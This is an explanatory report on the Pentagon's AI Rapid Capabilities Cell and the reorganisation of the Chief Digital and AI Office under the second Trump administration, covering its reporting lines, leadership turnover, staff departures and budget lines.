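# The Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell under the Second Trump Administration

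## What the cell was set up to do, and where it stood in January 2025

The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell was a small team that the US Defense Department launched on 11 December 2024 to bring new kinds of AI into military use faster. It focused on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and especially on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which usually come from commercial laboratories. The cell was part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, whose head is also called the CDAO. It started with about $100 million, some five weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House.

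In August 2025 the new leadership moved the CDAO one level down the Pentagon hierarchy. Supporters argue that the move put the office where it could deliver faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, calls it "an effective demotion." Assessing either description requires knowing what the office and the cell had before the move.

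The department has had two names since September 2025. A presidential order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), allows officials to use "Department of War" as a secondary title in correspondence, public statements and other non-statutory documents, but the legal name remains the Department of Defense until Congress changes it. The House passed a defense bill containing the new name in July 2026 (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026), and a Senate committee approved a similar clause. In late October the Pentagon's chief spokesman was still urging Congress to keep the language in the final bill, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*.

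### The parent office and its partner

Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense under President Biden, created the CDAO in a December 2021 memorandum. It opened on 1 February 2022 and, after absorbing four older organisations, reached full operation on 1 June (Defense News, 2022). The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which dated from 2018, was responsible for turning AI research into tools the forces could use. The Defense Digital Service sent software specialists to urgent problems. The Chief Data Officer's staff worked on making data usable across the department. Advana, a platform for collecting and analysing that data, came from the comptroller, who runs the Pentagon's finances.

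In the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks had the head of the new office report directly to the deputy secretary, and through the deputy to the secretary. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had started out lower, under the department's chief information officer. According to the Congressional Research Service, Hicks later said the aim was an "empowered" chief. The chief data officer's staff moved to the CDAO in the merger, but a 2019 law required the data officer personally to keep reporting through the chief information officer.

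From the start, the office was responsible for both policy and delivery. Its policy work was to write the department's strategy for data and AI and remove obstacles to their use, while its delivery work was to provide shared digital infrastructure and spread tools already proven somewhere. For this work, Hicks gave the chief access to all of the department's data, the buying authority of the old AI center, special hiring rules and the right to request waivers from department regulations. A team inside the office could draw on all of these, with only the chief between it and the deputy secretary.

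The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the cell's partner at launch, in 2015 to get commercial technology into the military faster, and DIU has awarded agreements for 450 prototypes, according to *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. DIU's director reports directly to the secretary of defense, as the law requires.

### Task Force Lima

The cell grew out of an earlier, more cautious effort. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared, Hicks established Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to examine generative AI and recommend how the department could use it responsibly (CDAO, 2023). Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo led the task force, which reviewed hundreds of workflows, sorted the promising ones into 15 areas, and built a community of more than 800 people from the department, universities and industry. It advised units but had no authority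 over their projects. Lugo told GovCIO Media & Research, in *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, that it gave units information and limits and left the decisions to them.

Task Force Lima found that units across the forces were already trying out large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but were having trouble moving from trials to wider use. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) attributes this partly to the technology and partly to the Pentagon. Models invent facts, cannot explain their answers and open new security holes, and the methods for testing them are underdeveloped. At the Pentagon, even the most advanced trials were short of computing power. Procurement rules written for hardware were poorly suited to software that changes every few months, and the process for approving new systems for military networks was too slow to keep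 up with the threats it was meant to guard against.

The summary therefore recommended that the department keep running pilots, include testers in them, arrange licences for frontier models on its own networks and buy much more computing capacity, including classified cloud. It recommended using commercial products wherever they were good enough and spending the department's own research money only where they fell short. It also called for faster expansion of NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, two experimental chatbots on secured military systems, so that employees would have less reason to paste sensitive material into public ones.

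The CDAO recommended closing the task force as an independent unit and dividing its work among several offices. But the CDAO is the lead office for every item in the list, with the DIU, the chief information officer and others in support. The summary does not mention a rapid capabilities cell.

Radha Plumb, who had headed the CDAO since 2024, announced the cell at a Pentagon briefing on 11 December and closed the task force the same day. She said the task force had been given 18 months but had got so far in 12 that the office could move on to "actual execution". The change of administration may have been another reason. Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon launches new generative AI 'cell' with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024), pointed out that on the original schedule the recommendations would have arrived after Biden's appointees had left. Both explanations could be true, but work did not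 run at full speed throughout. In October DefenseScoop, a trade publication that covers military technology, still could not get a direct answer about the final report. It was told only that the CDAO was reviewing the findings in light of Biden's new national security memorandum on AI.

### Four jobs and $100 million

The cell took over the task force's 15 areas, which the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* web page divides into two groups. Eight concern warfighting: command and control (including support for commanders' decisions), operational planning, logistics, weapons development, uncrewed systems, intelligence, information operations and cyber operations. The other seven concern running the Pentagon as an organisation, which it calls enterprise management: financial systems, health care records, human resources, supply chains, legal analysis, procurement, and software development and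 cybersecurity.

The money came from the research budgets for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon's fact sheet and Plumb's briefing split it into four lines.

| Funding line | Amount | Purpose | Timetable at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business awards | $40 million | Generative AI products from small and non-traditional suppliers | Awards in mid-January 2025 |
| Frontier AI pilots | $35 million | Four trials, two in warfighting and two in enterprise management | Immediate start, in 90-day increments |
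| Computing and sandboxes | $20 million | Test environments with four cloud companies | Two in mid-January, two by summer 2025 |
| User experiments | $5 million | Troops trying out new models and reporting back | Through an existing series of exercises |

The cell may not have controlled all of this. *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*, Joseph Clark's account for the department's news service, lists the small-business awards separately, as funding the CDAO would award, which would put the cell's own share nearer $60 million. The money was also start-up funding. The next administration could keep spending what was left after fiscal year 2025 ended that September, because research funds stay usable beyond the year for which Congress appropriates them.

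These lines involved four functions, which can operate separately. An office can provide commercial chatbots without running pilots, or keep a contracting route open after the team that opened it is gone.

The cell's main job was to run pilots. AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell* quotes at length Plumb's description of the three steps. The cell would first try out a technology through quick experiments and prototypes. It would then assess whether the technology worked, whether troops or office staff used it, and whether the department could sustain it at larger scale. If the results were good, the CDAO, a military branch or another part of the department would buy it for wider use through an established purchasing route. Combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber, would take part in the trials. GovCIO Media & Research named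 command and control, decision support, software development and cybersecurity as the first subjects.

Plumb gave no date for putting any of the technology into service because that depended on how it performed, but compared the effort with the department's project to share battle data between commands worldwide, which had gone from experiment to a first usable version in nine to twelve months. The work also included safety testing. Plumb told reporters that "better brakes make faster trains," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, and explained that a model had to reach a set level of reliability, which would vary by use, before deployment.

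The cell's second function was to provide shared infrastructure, in response to the task force's complaint about computing power. Plumb planned a sandbox with each of the four companies on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment for building and testing software without touching live systems. The cell was also to work out what computing power and data the whole department would need to develop AI at scale. The shared infrastructure was the part of the cell's work most likely to outlast any particular pilot, because other teams could build on it.

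The cell was meant to give companies a way to sell to the Pentagon. A firm could post a pitch video on Tradewinds, the CDAO's online marketplace, or send a short proposal to one of the DIU's open calls for commercial products. Small firms could also compete for the $40 million, and about 400 had applied by launch day, according to Breaking Defense. Tradewinds and the DIU's calls already existed, and Plumb described the approach as an extension of Open DAGIR, a scheme from May 2024 under which the CDAO runs competitions to buy industry software and fit it into government-owned systems (CDAO, 2025). The cell added a funded team looking specifically for generative AI.

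Finally, the cell was to have troops try frontier models that were still being tested. This would happen during the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a quarterly series in which combatant commands try new software. Clark reported that users would give feedback directly to the developers. The planned number of users was small for a department that employs millions. Jon Elliott, the cell's deputy director, told GovCIO Media & Research that the team wanted to learn what happens when "hundreds to thousands of users" have such tools all the time.

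### The cell at the change of administration

The launch was part of a larger restructuring, which Plumb explained a week later in DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon's AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential transition*. From 6 January 2025, the cell and a sister team, the Advanced C2 Accelerator Cell, which worked on command-and-control software, would report directly to the head of the CDAO. A new directorate for "scaled capabilities" would run the products that were ready for general use, including Advana. Once the cells had found a tool and shown that it worked, the directorate would take it over.

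"The intent is that they should work themselves out of a business," Plumb said of the two cells. Plumb's example was Maven, an AI-assisted command system that the office had spread to several combatant commands. The office now planned to move Maven from the accelerator to the permanent platforms team, though without a date. If the cell was designed to make itself unnecessary, its disappearance would not count as failure, provided that its tools and functions had already moved elsewhere.

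The cell still existed on paper three and a half weeks into the new administration. The CDAO's organisation chart of 13 February 2025 has separate boxes for the "Director, AI Rapid Capabilities Cell", the director of the command-and-control accelerator, and deputies for policy, for scaled capabilities, and for acquisition and assurance. The chart lists posts but does not show who held them or how many people worked in the cell. It also leaves some doubt about the extent of the cell's remit. DefenseScoop had reported in December that the cell would take in the office's maturing work on AI assurance, which involves checking whether systems are reliable and safe, but in February a deputy still had assurance in the job title.

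The cell was not fully staffed when Plumb spoke in December. The office was in the last stages of recruiting a director, a candidate put forward by the DIU, but had not released a name. Lugo had moved to another project in the CDAO. Some of the task force's other leaders were moving to the cell, and Lugo later said that many of the task force's people would continue there with a larger scope. Much of the programme was also still ahead. The small-business awards and the first two sandboxes were due in mid-January, around the time Plumb was to leave.

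Plumb did not expect the change of president to do much harm. Plumb told DefenseScoop that the rest of the office were career and technical staff who would "just stay", so much of the priority work would continue. A hiring push had left the CDAO almost fully staffed, and Margie Palmieri, the principal deputy, would act as chief until Trump chose someone. Plumb also counted on bipartisan support for military AI. Breaking Defense was more guarded, suggesting that particular Biden-era projects might be cut even as the Pentagon's use of AI kept growing. Bipartisan support could protect AI funding without protecting this team, and Plumb's forecast for the team depended on the career staff staying.

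## Was the AI office demoted or put where it could deliver?

The CDAO continued to report directly to the deputy secretary for the first seven months of the new administration. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ended that arrangement on 14 August 2025 with a memorandum to senior officials and commanders. It gave "authority, direction, and control" of the office to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The change, which the Pentagon calls a realignment, took effect immediately. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* gives the main terms of the memo, which a source passed to the trade press.

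Until then the cell's director had reported to the head of the CDAO, who reported to the deputy secretary, the official who usually manages the department from day to day. Now the head of the CDAO reported to Michael, who reported to the deputy secretary, Feinberg.

Feinberg also gave Michael's staff 60 days to write an AI strategy for the whole department, with measurable outcomes and people accountable for each project. They also had to propose changes to the CDAO's charter, the directive that sets out the office's powers and duties. DefenseScoop puts the deadline for those changes at 120 days, while Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025) puts it at three months. The staff had 120 days to recommend who should run Advana and the Maven command system in the long term, and to set out what the two would cost to maintain and when they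 would be fully operational. The CDAO was to supply them with data, cost estimates and information about its workforce. Michael would update Feinberg every month.

With these assignments, the CDAO lost responsibilities as well as its place in the hierarchy. Writing the department's AI strategy had been one of its founding tasks, and Advana and Maven were among its most important products. Another office now led the planning for all three.

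### The Pentagon's case

Feinberg argued that one official should be in charge of AI. The memo's first two aims were to put AI strategy, development and implementation under the chief technology officer, and to connect research and engineering more closely with use in the field. On this view, the old arrangement separated the officials who developed technology from the office that put it into service. Feinberg wrote that joining them would create "a powerful innovation engine" running from laboratory to battlefield.

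The third aim was to settle who would look after the department's shared AI platforms and pay for them. This was a problem for Advana, which had begun as a way to make the Pentagon's accounts fit for audit and had then taken on so many other uses that it was overloaded. The fourth aim was to simplify management without changing the office's legal duties. A defense official told MeriTalk that the move would "not create additional review layers or bureaucratic processes."

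The department also presented the realignment as carrying out the White House's national AI policy, the AI Action Plan, which called on the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. In a statement six days after the memo, the CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the shift to an "AI-first" department, one that quickly adopts commercial AI and makes full use of its data.

Feinberg had added a level of management, even if Michael's staff kept the promise about review layers and never asked to approve an extra document. But the office's record under the old arrangement gave the Pentagon some grounds for trying another. DefenseScoop credits the CDAO with the Tradewinds marketplace, an AI adoption strategy and a first usable version of the project to share battle data between commands. It also reports that GAO had found the office had not properly defined or identified the department's AI workforce, that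 the inspector general was reviewing it, and that an internal review in 2023 had found some staff deeply dissatisfied with their leaders. Access to the deputy secretary had not prevented these problems, though a different superior probably would not have prevented them either.

### The critics' case

The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion" because Feinberg reversed Hicks's decision to place the CDAO higher than its predecessor.

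Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more concerned with how the forces would interpret the change. He told Breaking Defense that when an office is taken away from the deputy secretary, they hear "This isn't a priority," whatever the intention. He also noticed that Feinberg had not mentioned the CDAO's ties to the combatant commands, which had helped test and field its tools. The omission mattered for the cell because its pilot projects depended on the commands taking part.

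The CDAO had powers over policy, research and procurement, which the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries. An office reporting to the deputy secretary can work across all three areas with the backing of someone senior to all three officials. Under Michael, one of the three, the CDAO would need the cooperation of the other two for much of its work.

One former official, whom Breaking Defense did not name, said the move could be good news if it meant AI was becoming an ordinary part of the department's business. Each military service already had its own AI organisation, and industry was going the same way. But putting AI under a research chief seemed to the official to contradict the need to deploy it quickly and widely.

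Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far AI had already spread. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, called the demotion "pretty risky" and said its success would depend on whether the services had enough momentum to do without a powerful central office. Shanahan also thought the change would have made more sense later. Task Force Lima's findings from the end of 2024 support their view, at least for generative AI, which few units had taken beyond trials.

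### The precedent of the Defense Innovation Unit

The Pentagon had tried something similar with the DIU, which once reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. Senior defense officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence." Congress then required, in the fiscal 2024 defense authorization act, that the unit's director report to the secretary "without intervening authority." The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers consider the same direct reporting line for the CDAO, or ask GAO to study how different reporting lines affect the fielding of AI.

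The DIU precedent is the critics' best evidence because it involves the same superior and an office with a similar purpose. It makes their warning credible, but it doesn't prove that the realignment would slow the CDAO down. The officials were describing influence inside the Pentagon, and nobody has shown that the DIU delivered less technology while it reported to the under secretary, or more afterwards. The CDAO also runs large platforms that the whole department uses, so it may gain more than the DIU did from a superior who can secure long-term funding.

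### What the law protects

The CDAO's legal foundation is section 238 of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act, under which the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Two years later, Congress moved the center up by amending the section in *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (U.S. Congress, 2021) to require its director to report directly to the deputy secretary. The amendment also covered "any successor" to the center, so it applied to the CDAO when Hicks created it.

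But the requirement lasted only two years from 1 January 2021. To extend it, the deputy secretary had to decide that it should continue and notify the congressional defense committees at least 30 days before the period ended, by early December 2022. It is unclear whether Hicks sent such a notice. If she did not, the requirement expired and Feinberg was free to move the office. If she did, the realignment is hard to reconcile with the law, because the amendment set no end date for an extended reporting line. The Congressional Research Service does not suggest that Feinberg broke the law, and lists a fixed reporting line for the CDAO as something Congress could still impose.

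The rest of section 238 has no such time limit. It gives the office duties and a right to find, use and share data from across the department. These are the "statutory responsibilities" that Feinberg promised to preserve. The office can keep all of them and still report to a lower-ranking official.

Congress has considered the office several times since August 2025 without restoring its direct reporting line. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the fiscal 2026 defense bill provided for a steering committee on AI more advanced than any that now exists, and listed the under secretary and the CDAO as separate members. A seat on the committee gives the chief a voice among senior officials but does not change whom the chief reports to.

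In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed moving the office again. Its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also serve as chief information officer. Committee staff said this official would oversee the CDAO, which would remain a separate entity, according to DefenseScoop's *SASC proposes reorganization of Pentagon's IT, cyber leadership* (2026). The senators said they wanted to bring AI into cyber operations. Their plan would take the office away from Michael but leave it one level below the deputy secretary. It would also put military AI back under the chief information officer, where the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center started in 2018, although that official would now have a higher rank.

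The research provisions of the House committee's bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), contain no matching transfer. The bill would strengthen the under secretary for research and engineering, who would review the research budgets of the military services and defense agencies and certify whether they were adequate. It would also give the DIU a new duty to help the services' buying offices find commercial products, without changing its reporting line to the secretary. Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a separate amendment that would rewrite section 238 around the CDAO and preparations for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts in many fields. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would require the Pentagon to report on the office's performance and any faults in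 its structure, but does not specify who the office's chief should report to.

None of the fiscal 2027 proposals had become law by late October 2026, when the Pentagon's chief spokesman was still urging Congress to keep the department's new name in the final bill.

### Hegseth's January 2026 memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended Michael's authority well beyond the CDAO in a memo signed on 9 January 2026 and released three days later. In the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), Hegseth complained of overlapping organisations and "confused authority" and made the under secretary for research and engineering the department's only chief technology officer. A single group under Michael replaced three committees that had coordinated innovation.

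Michael leads what Hegseth calls the innovation ecosystem, which now consists of six organisations: the CDAO, the DIU, the research agency DARPA, the Strategic Capabilities Office (which finds new uses for existing weapons), the Test Resource Management Center and the Office of Strategic Capital (which steers private investment towards military needs). He must review each one's strategy and projects every year.

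Hegseth put the six on different terms. The CDAO stayed where Feinberg had placed it. The DIU and the Strategic Capabilities Office were to become field activities, which provide a service shared across the military branches. Michael has "overall supervision" of them, which covers administration, budgets, planning and coordinating their strategies. For the DIU, that supervision is subject to the law that gives its director a direct line to the secretary. According to DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026), the director keeps that line and the rank of principal staff assistant, a senior adviser to the secretary. The Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced its new status on 14 January and said that its core mission had not changed.

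| | CDAO | DIU |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to in January 2025 | Deputy secretary | Secretary |
| Reports to under the January 2026 memo | Under secretary for research and engineering | Secretary |
| Michael's power over it | "Authority, direction, and control" | "Overall supervision" |
| Legal protection of a direct line | Ended after 2022, unless the deputy secretary extended it | In force until Congress changes it |

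The DIU's protection may be weaker in practice than on paper. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* points out that Ash Carter created the unit as defense secretary and personally championed it. Its director can still bypass Michael, but Hegseth and Feinberg are unlikely to welcome that so soon after putting him in charge. Michael was also the unit's acting director at the time, so for a while he was both the supervisor and the person with the right to bypass the supervisor.

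When the CDAO and the DIU launched the cell in December 2024, they reported to different Pentagon leaders. Michael now oversees both and can settle their disputes over money or responsibilities, but the CDAO can no longer go directly to the deputy secretary if he decides against it. Hegseth's memo does not mention the cell, but it splits two functions the cell had combined between the two offices. It makes the DIU the department's main contact for new commercial suppliers and describes the CDAO as a provider of AI and data infrastructure to the rest of the department.

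Outside experts were divided over the plan, though less sharply than in August. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Mike Brown, a former DIU director, said the innovation offices had multiplied confusingly and that the memo brought them into "some rational design." Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thought the Pentagon was turning the CDAO from the clearinghouse for every AI programme into an office focused on data. Clark approved, comparing AI to electricity, which many systems need but which does not require its own programme. Shanahan liked the reasons for bringing the offices together but expected friction because the boundaries between Michael's role and those of the DIU and the CDAO had blurred.

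The memo supports the Pentagon's case more than the critics', mainly because it gave Michael more authority. In August the CDAO had moved down to report to Michael, an under secretary. By January he oversaw the whole innovation system, and Hegseth said publicly that Michael would report face-to-face every day. Hegseth also put the CDAO in charge of seven priority AI projects and ordered any organisation that refused it data to explain the refusal to Michael within seven days. These changes are difficult to reconcile with Shanahan's warning that the forces would see AI as a low priority. But the critics are right that the CDAO lost rank and independence. Its influence now depends on Michael's standing with Hegseth and on Michael's willingness to use that standing for the office.

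It has become harder to tell who is in charge of what below the head of the office. In November 2026, after the CDAO had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, its website listed only its chief and principal deputy. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons would not describe the office's current structure or confirm who ran Maven. Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, told Vincent that the name of the person running a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail."

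## How much leadership, staff and money the office lost

Five people headed the CDAO between January 2025 and January 2026, and four headed the DIU between January 2025 and October 2026.

| Office | Head | In charge |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO | Radha Plumb | April 2024 to January 2025 |
| CDAO | Margaret Palmieri (acting) | January to April 2025 |
| CDAO | Douglas Matty | April to December 2025 |
| CDAO | Andrew Mapes (acting) | December 2025 to January 2026 |
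| CDAO | Cameron Stanley | From January 2026 |
| DIU | Doug Beck | Until August 2025 |
| DIU | Emil Michael (acting) | From August 2025, and still in January 2026 |
| DIU | Owen West | In post by July 2026, until October 2026 |
| DIU | Travis Metz (acting) | From October 2026 |

Under the structure Plumb left in place, each change in the office's leadership gave the cell's director a new boss, who could keep, redirect or drop the cell's projects.

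Palmieri had been the office's deputy since early 2022 and had run it several times between permanent chiefs. She left in August 2025, the month of the realignment. According to DefenseScoop's *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub*, the new leadership had still not said publicly what it wanted the office to become.

Matty, a retired Army officer who had directed the Army's AI task force, was the new administration's first permanent choice to lead the office. He stayed about eight months before moving to Golden Dome, the planned U.S. missile defense system. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* reports that he left a week after the Pentagon opened its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, while the office was rushing to carry out several department-wide projects.

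Mapes provided some continuity after joining the front office in spring 2025 to cover the duties of executive director and chief of staff. Mapes was principal deputy by December and still spoke publicly for the office in May 2026, when Stanley was in charge.

### The DIU turns to drones

Beck left in the same month as the realignment, and Michael, who had just gained authority over the CDAO, became acting director of the DIU. West, the next permanent director, had run the Pentagon's team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House's cost-cutting campaign. That team had about 12 people in the summer of 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *$2.3B in DOGE Cuts Buried in Air and Space Force Budget Proposal*.

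Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, reports that West cut the unit's technology portfolios from seven to three, which focus on drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs" (networks that link many sensors to many weapons). In October 2026 West took leave to run the Pentagon's new organisation for buying uncrewed systems, and his deputy, Metz, became acting director. Metz is a former venture capital investor who had led the department's billion-dollar drone programme. Both men report to Hegseth.

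The DIU's new portfolios leave less room for its partnership with the cell. They overlap with a few of the cell's 15 areas, mainly uncrewed systems and command and control, but don't clearly cover the seven that involve office work, such as health care records and legal analysis. The DIU is still the main contact for new commercial suppliers, but a company with a tool for financial systems, for example, is now less likely to find a team there that wants one.

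### Who left the CDAO

Plumb's forecast that the career staff would stay soon failed. In May 2025 one official told DefenseScoop that the office was "clearly in crisis".

The first exits were in the front office. Chris Skaluba, the executive director and acting principal deputy, and Amy Schafer, the chief of staff, were both due to leave in early April 2025, after about a year in their posts. By May DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* could list several more senior people who had gone, some of whom had run work that the cell depended on:

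- Jock Padgett had led the command-and-control accelerator, the cell's sister team.
- Matt Strohmeyer had run the Global Information Dominance Experiments, the exercises in which troops were to try out frontier models.
- Bonnie Evangelista had been acting deputy for acquisition and assurance.
- Garrett Berntsen had been deputy for mission analytics.
- Jennifer Hay had directed the Defense Digital Service, and nearly all of its 14-person team left too.

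The office did not announce replacements for any of them, or say who was now in charge of Advana or algorithmic warfare.

No office-wide headcount is public, so outsiders can't tell what share of the staff left. CDAO spokespersons repeatedly refused to say how many employees had joined the deferred resignation program, which kept federal civilians who agreed to resign on paid leave until a set date.

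GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that the Pentagon approved about 53,200 deferred resignations across the department, equal to roughly 7 per cent of the 793,000 civilians it employed in January 2025. A hiring freeze that began on 28 February also led it to hire about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. Accounts from current and former officials suggest that the CDAO lost a larger share of its people than the department did, at least among senior and technical staff, but these accounts are not a count.

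Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* reports that the CDAO lost two top architects and their supporting staff in the cuts, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". The wording is ambiguous, but the passage is about the effort to modernise Advana, so the figure seems to apply to that effort rather than the whole office. One official separately put the cut in contract staff at 80 per cent.

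Advana also shows why losing a few specialists can delay a large programme. The Pentagon has to verify the security and reliability of software, hardware and data before using them, and connecting a single new data source can take months. It also needs people who know where data is held across dozens of organisations. When those people left, promised upgrades were delayed, and in the summer of 2025 the department suspended a planned 10-year, $15 billion contract meant to bring in more companies. Some officials told Defense One that isolated groups of users had already gone back to phoning and emailing for information.

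The Pentagon replied that "claims of dysfunction are unfounded". A person familiar with the contracts also disputed the link to DOGE, attributing the reduction in contract staff to normal turnover between contracts. The CDAO had paused development of the overloaded Advana platform in June 2024, before the election, so the platform's problems predate the cuts, although the cuts removed people who were supposed to fix them. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the department has since split Advana, now called the War Data Platform, into three programmes.

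### Why people left

The officials who spoke to DefenseScoop in May 2025 blamed the administration's workforce cuts and uncertainty about the office's future. Several said leaders were considering merging the CDAO with other organisations, including the DIU. DOGE officials were also phoning current and former staff to ask about the office's leadership, culture and problems.

Michael gave a different explanation in December. He told DefenseScoop that the office had once had "some excitement around it" and great engineers, but that "a lot of the good talent left" because its work was not turning into anything the forces could use.

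The timing supports the insiders' account. The office was nearly fully staffed in December 2024, and the departures were concentrated in the first months of the new administration, during the hiring freeze and the resignation offers. Frustration with slow delivery would more likely have driven people out gradually, and earlier. Michael also said that he had known the office only from the outside before he joined the Pentagon on 20 May. By then, the people on DefenseScoop's list had already left or announced that they would. The realignment came in August, too late to have caused that first wave of departures.

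Michael's explanation is partly plausible. The 2023 internal review had already found discontent, and staff who doubted the office may have been more willing to accept an offer of months of paid leave. Dismissals were also not the main cause of the losses, at least at first. DefenseScoop's *Internal email highlights how CDAO is responding to DOGE-inspired workforce reduction campaign* describes a March 2025 email in which Palmieri told staff that the office had not dismissed any probationary employees, the recently hired or promoted workers who were easiest to remove. She also said that new guidance gave the office more room to request exemptions from the hiring freeze. The official who spoke of a crisis said some colleagues had left "simply by choice".

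The office publicly presented the changes as improvements. A defense official said in May that many of the personnel moves matched people better to the office's functions, and that those leaving had good prospects in the private sector. The better-known claim of "minimal mission impact" concerned only the office's chief technology officer directorate, which the CDAO abolished as part of the department's efficiency drive. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*, an official argues that the office could manage without it because each of the other directorates had a strong technical workforce of its own. The departure of technical employees weakens that argument. The official would not say where the directorate's people, duties and money had gone.

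By December Michael was trying to rebuild the staff. He said recruitment was "really hard right now" because people with advanced AI skills could earn much more in industry. He was instead offering them important work, a chance to learn and a large impact. The office has not published how many people it hired from industry in 2026, so it is impossible to tell whether the new arrivals made up for the departures.

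### Where the money went

The office's funding is easier to trace than its staffing and leadership, although the names of the budget lines can mislead. The Pentagon comptroller's annual R-1 book lists every program element, or numbered line, in the defense research budget. The table combines figures for the three most relevant lines from the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) and the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). It covers only the regular annual budget, in millions of dollars.

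| Program element | 2025 enacted | 2025 actual | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO demonstration and validation (0604123D8Z) | 383.0 | 330.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Alpha-1 Development Activities (0604133D8Z) | 53.3 | 48.5 | 441.8 | 395.9 | 969.8 |
| CDAO Activities (0606135D8Z) | 9.3 | 8.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, before rounding | 445.5 | 387.7 | 451.0 | 404.9 | 981.0 |

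The Pentagon's 2026 budget request moved money out of the two lines that carry the CDAO's name and into Alpha-1, a line for AI tools and services that the whole department can share. The two CDAO lines lost almost all their funding compared with the 2025 budget, and the larger, for demonstrating and validating new technology, fell by nearly 98 per cent. Alpha-1 grew more than eightfold, so the total for the three lines hardly changed.

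Budget documents list more than $340 million for the abolished directorate in fiscal 2024, and the demonstration and validation line came to $340.9 million that year. The close match suggests that the directorate managed that line, in which case most of its budget was for projects rather than for running a technology chief's office. When the directorate closed, most of the money for such projects appears to have moved to Alpha-1.

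For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the three budget lines about 10 per cent less than the Pentagon had requested. This was also less than Congress had provided for 2025, but slightly more than the Pentagon's final figure for that year. The 2026 defense appropriation became law on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026).

The tax and spending law of July 2025 more than made up the difference by providing defense funds outside the annual budget. The Pentagon planned to put $250 million of these funds into Alpha-1 in fiscal 2026 and $5 million into demonstration and validation, bringing the 2026 total to about $660 million. For 2027 it has requested almost $1.5 billion for Alpha-1 alone, including $500 million outside the regular budget that Congress would have to approve separately.

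### Responsible AI and Frontier AI

The smallest of the three lines, 0606135D8Z, shows how hard it can be to tell a transfer from a cut. It paid for the CDAO's Responsible AI division, which develops methods for checking that military AI is safe and reliable. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a commercial summary of the budget documents, lists a toolkit for project teams, an online portal for AI assurance and standard forms for documenting data and models. The division also supported the department's programme for red-teaming frontier AI, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

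The line received about $13 million in fiscal 2024. Congress provided $9.3 million for 2025, and the Pentagon requested nothing for 2026. According to HigherGov, the department was "consolidating and realigning" this work and still planned more trials of the toolkit and new testing tools in 2026. Some of the tools were to move to other CDAO directorates or elsewhere in the department. At least part of the work seems to have moved to Alpha-1, whose summary lists the adoption of responsible AI and the creation of testing tools among its purposes. Alpha-1's budget is more than 40 times as large as the old line's, but the public figures do not show how much of it goes to this work, so the work's funding may have risen or fallen.

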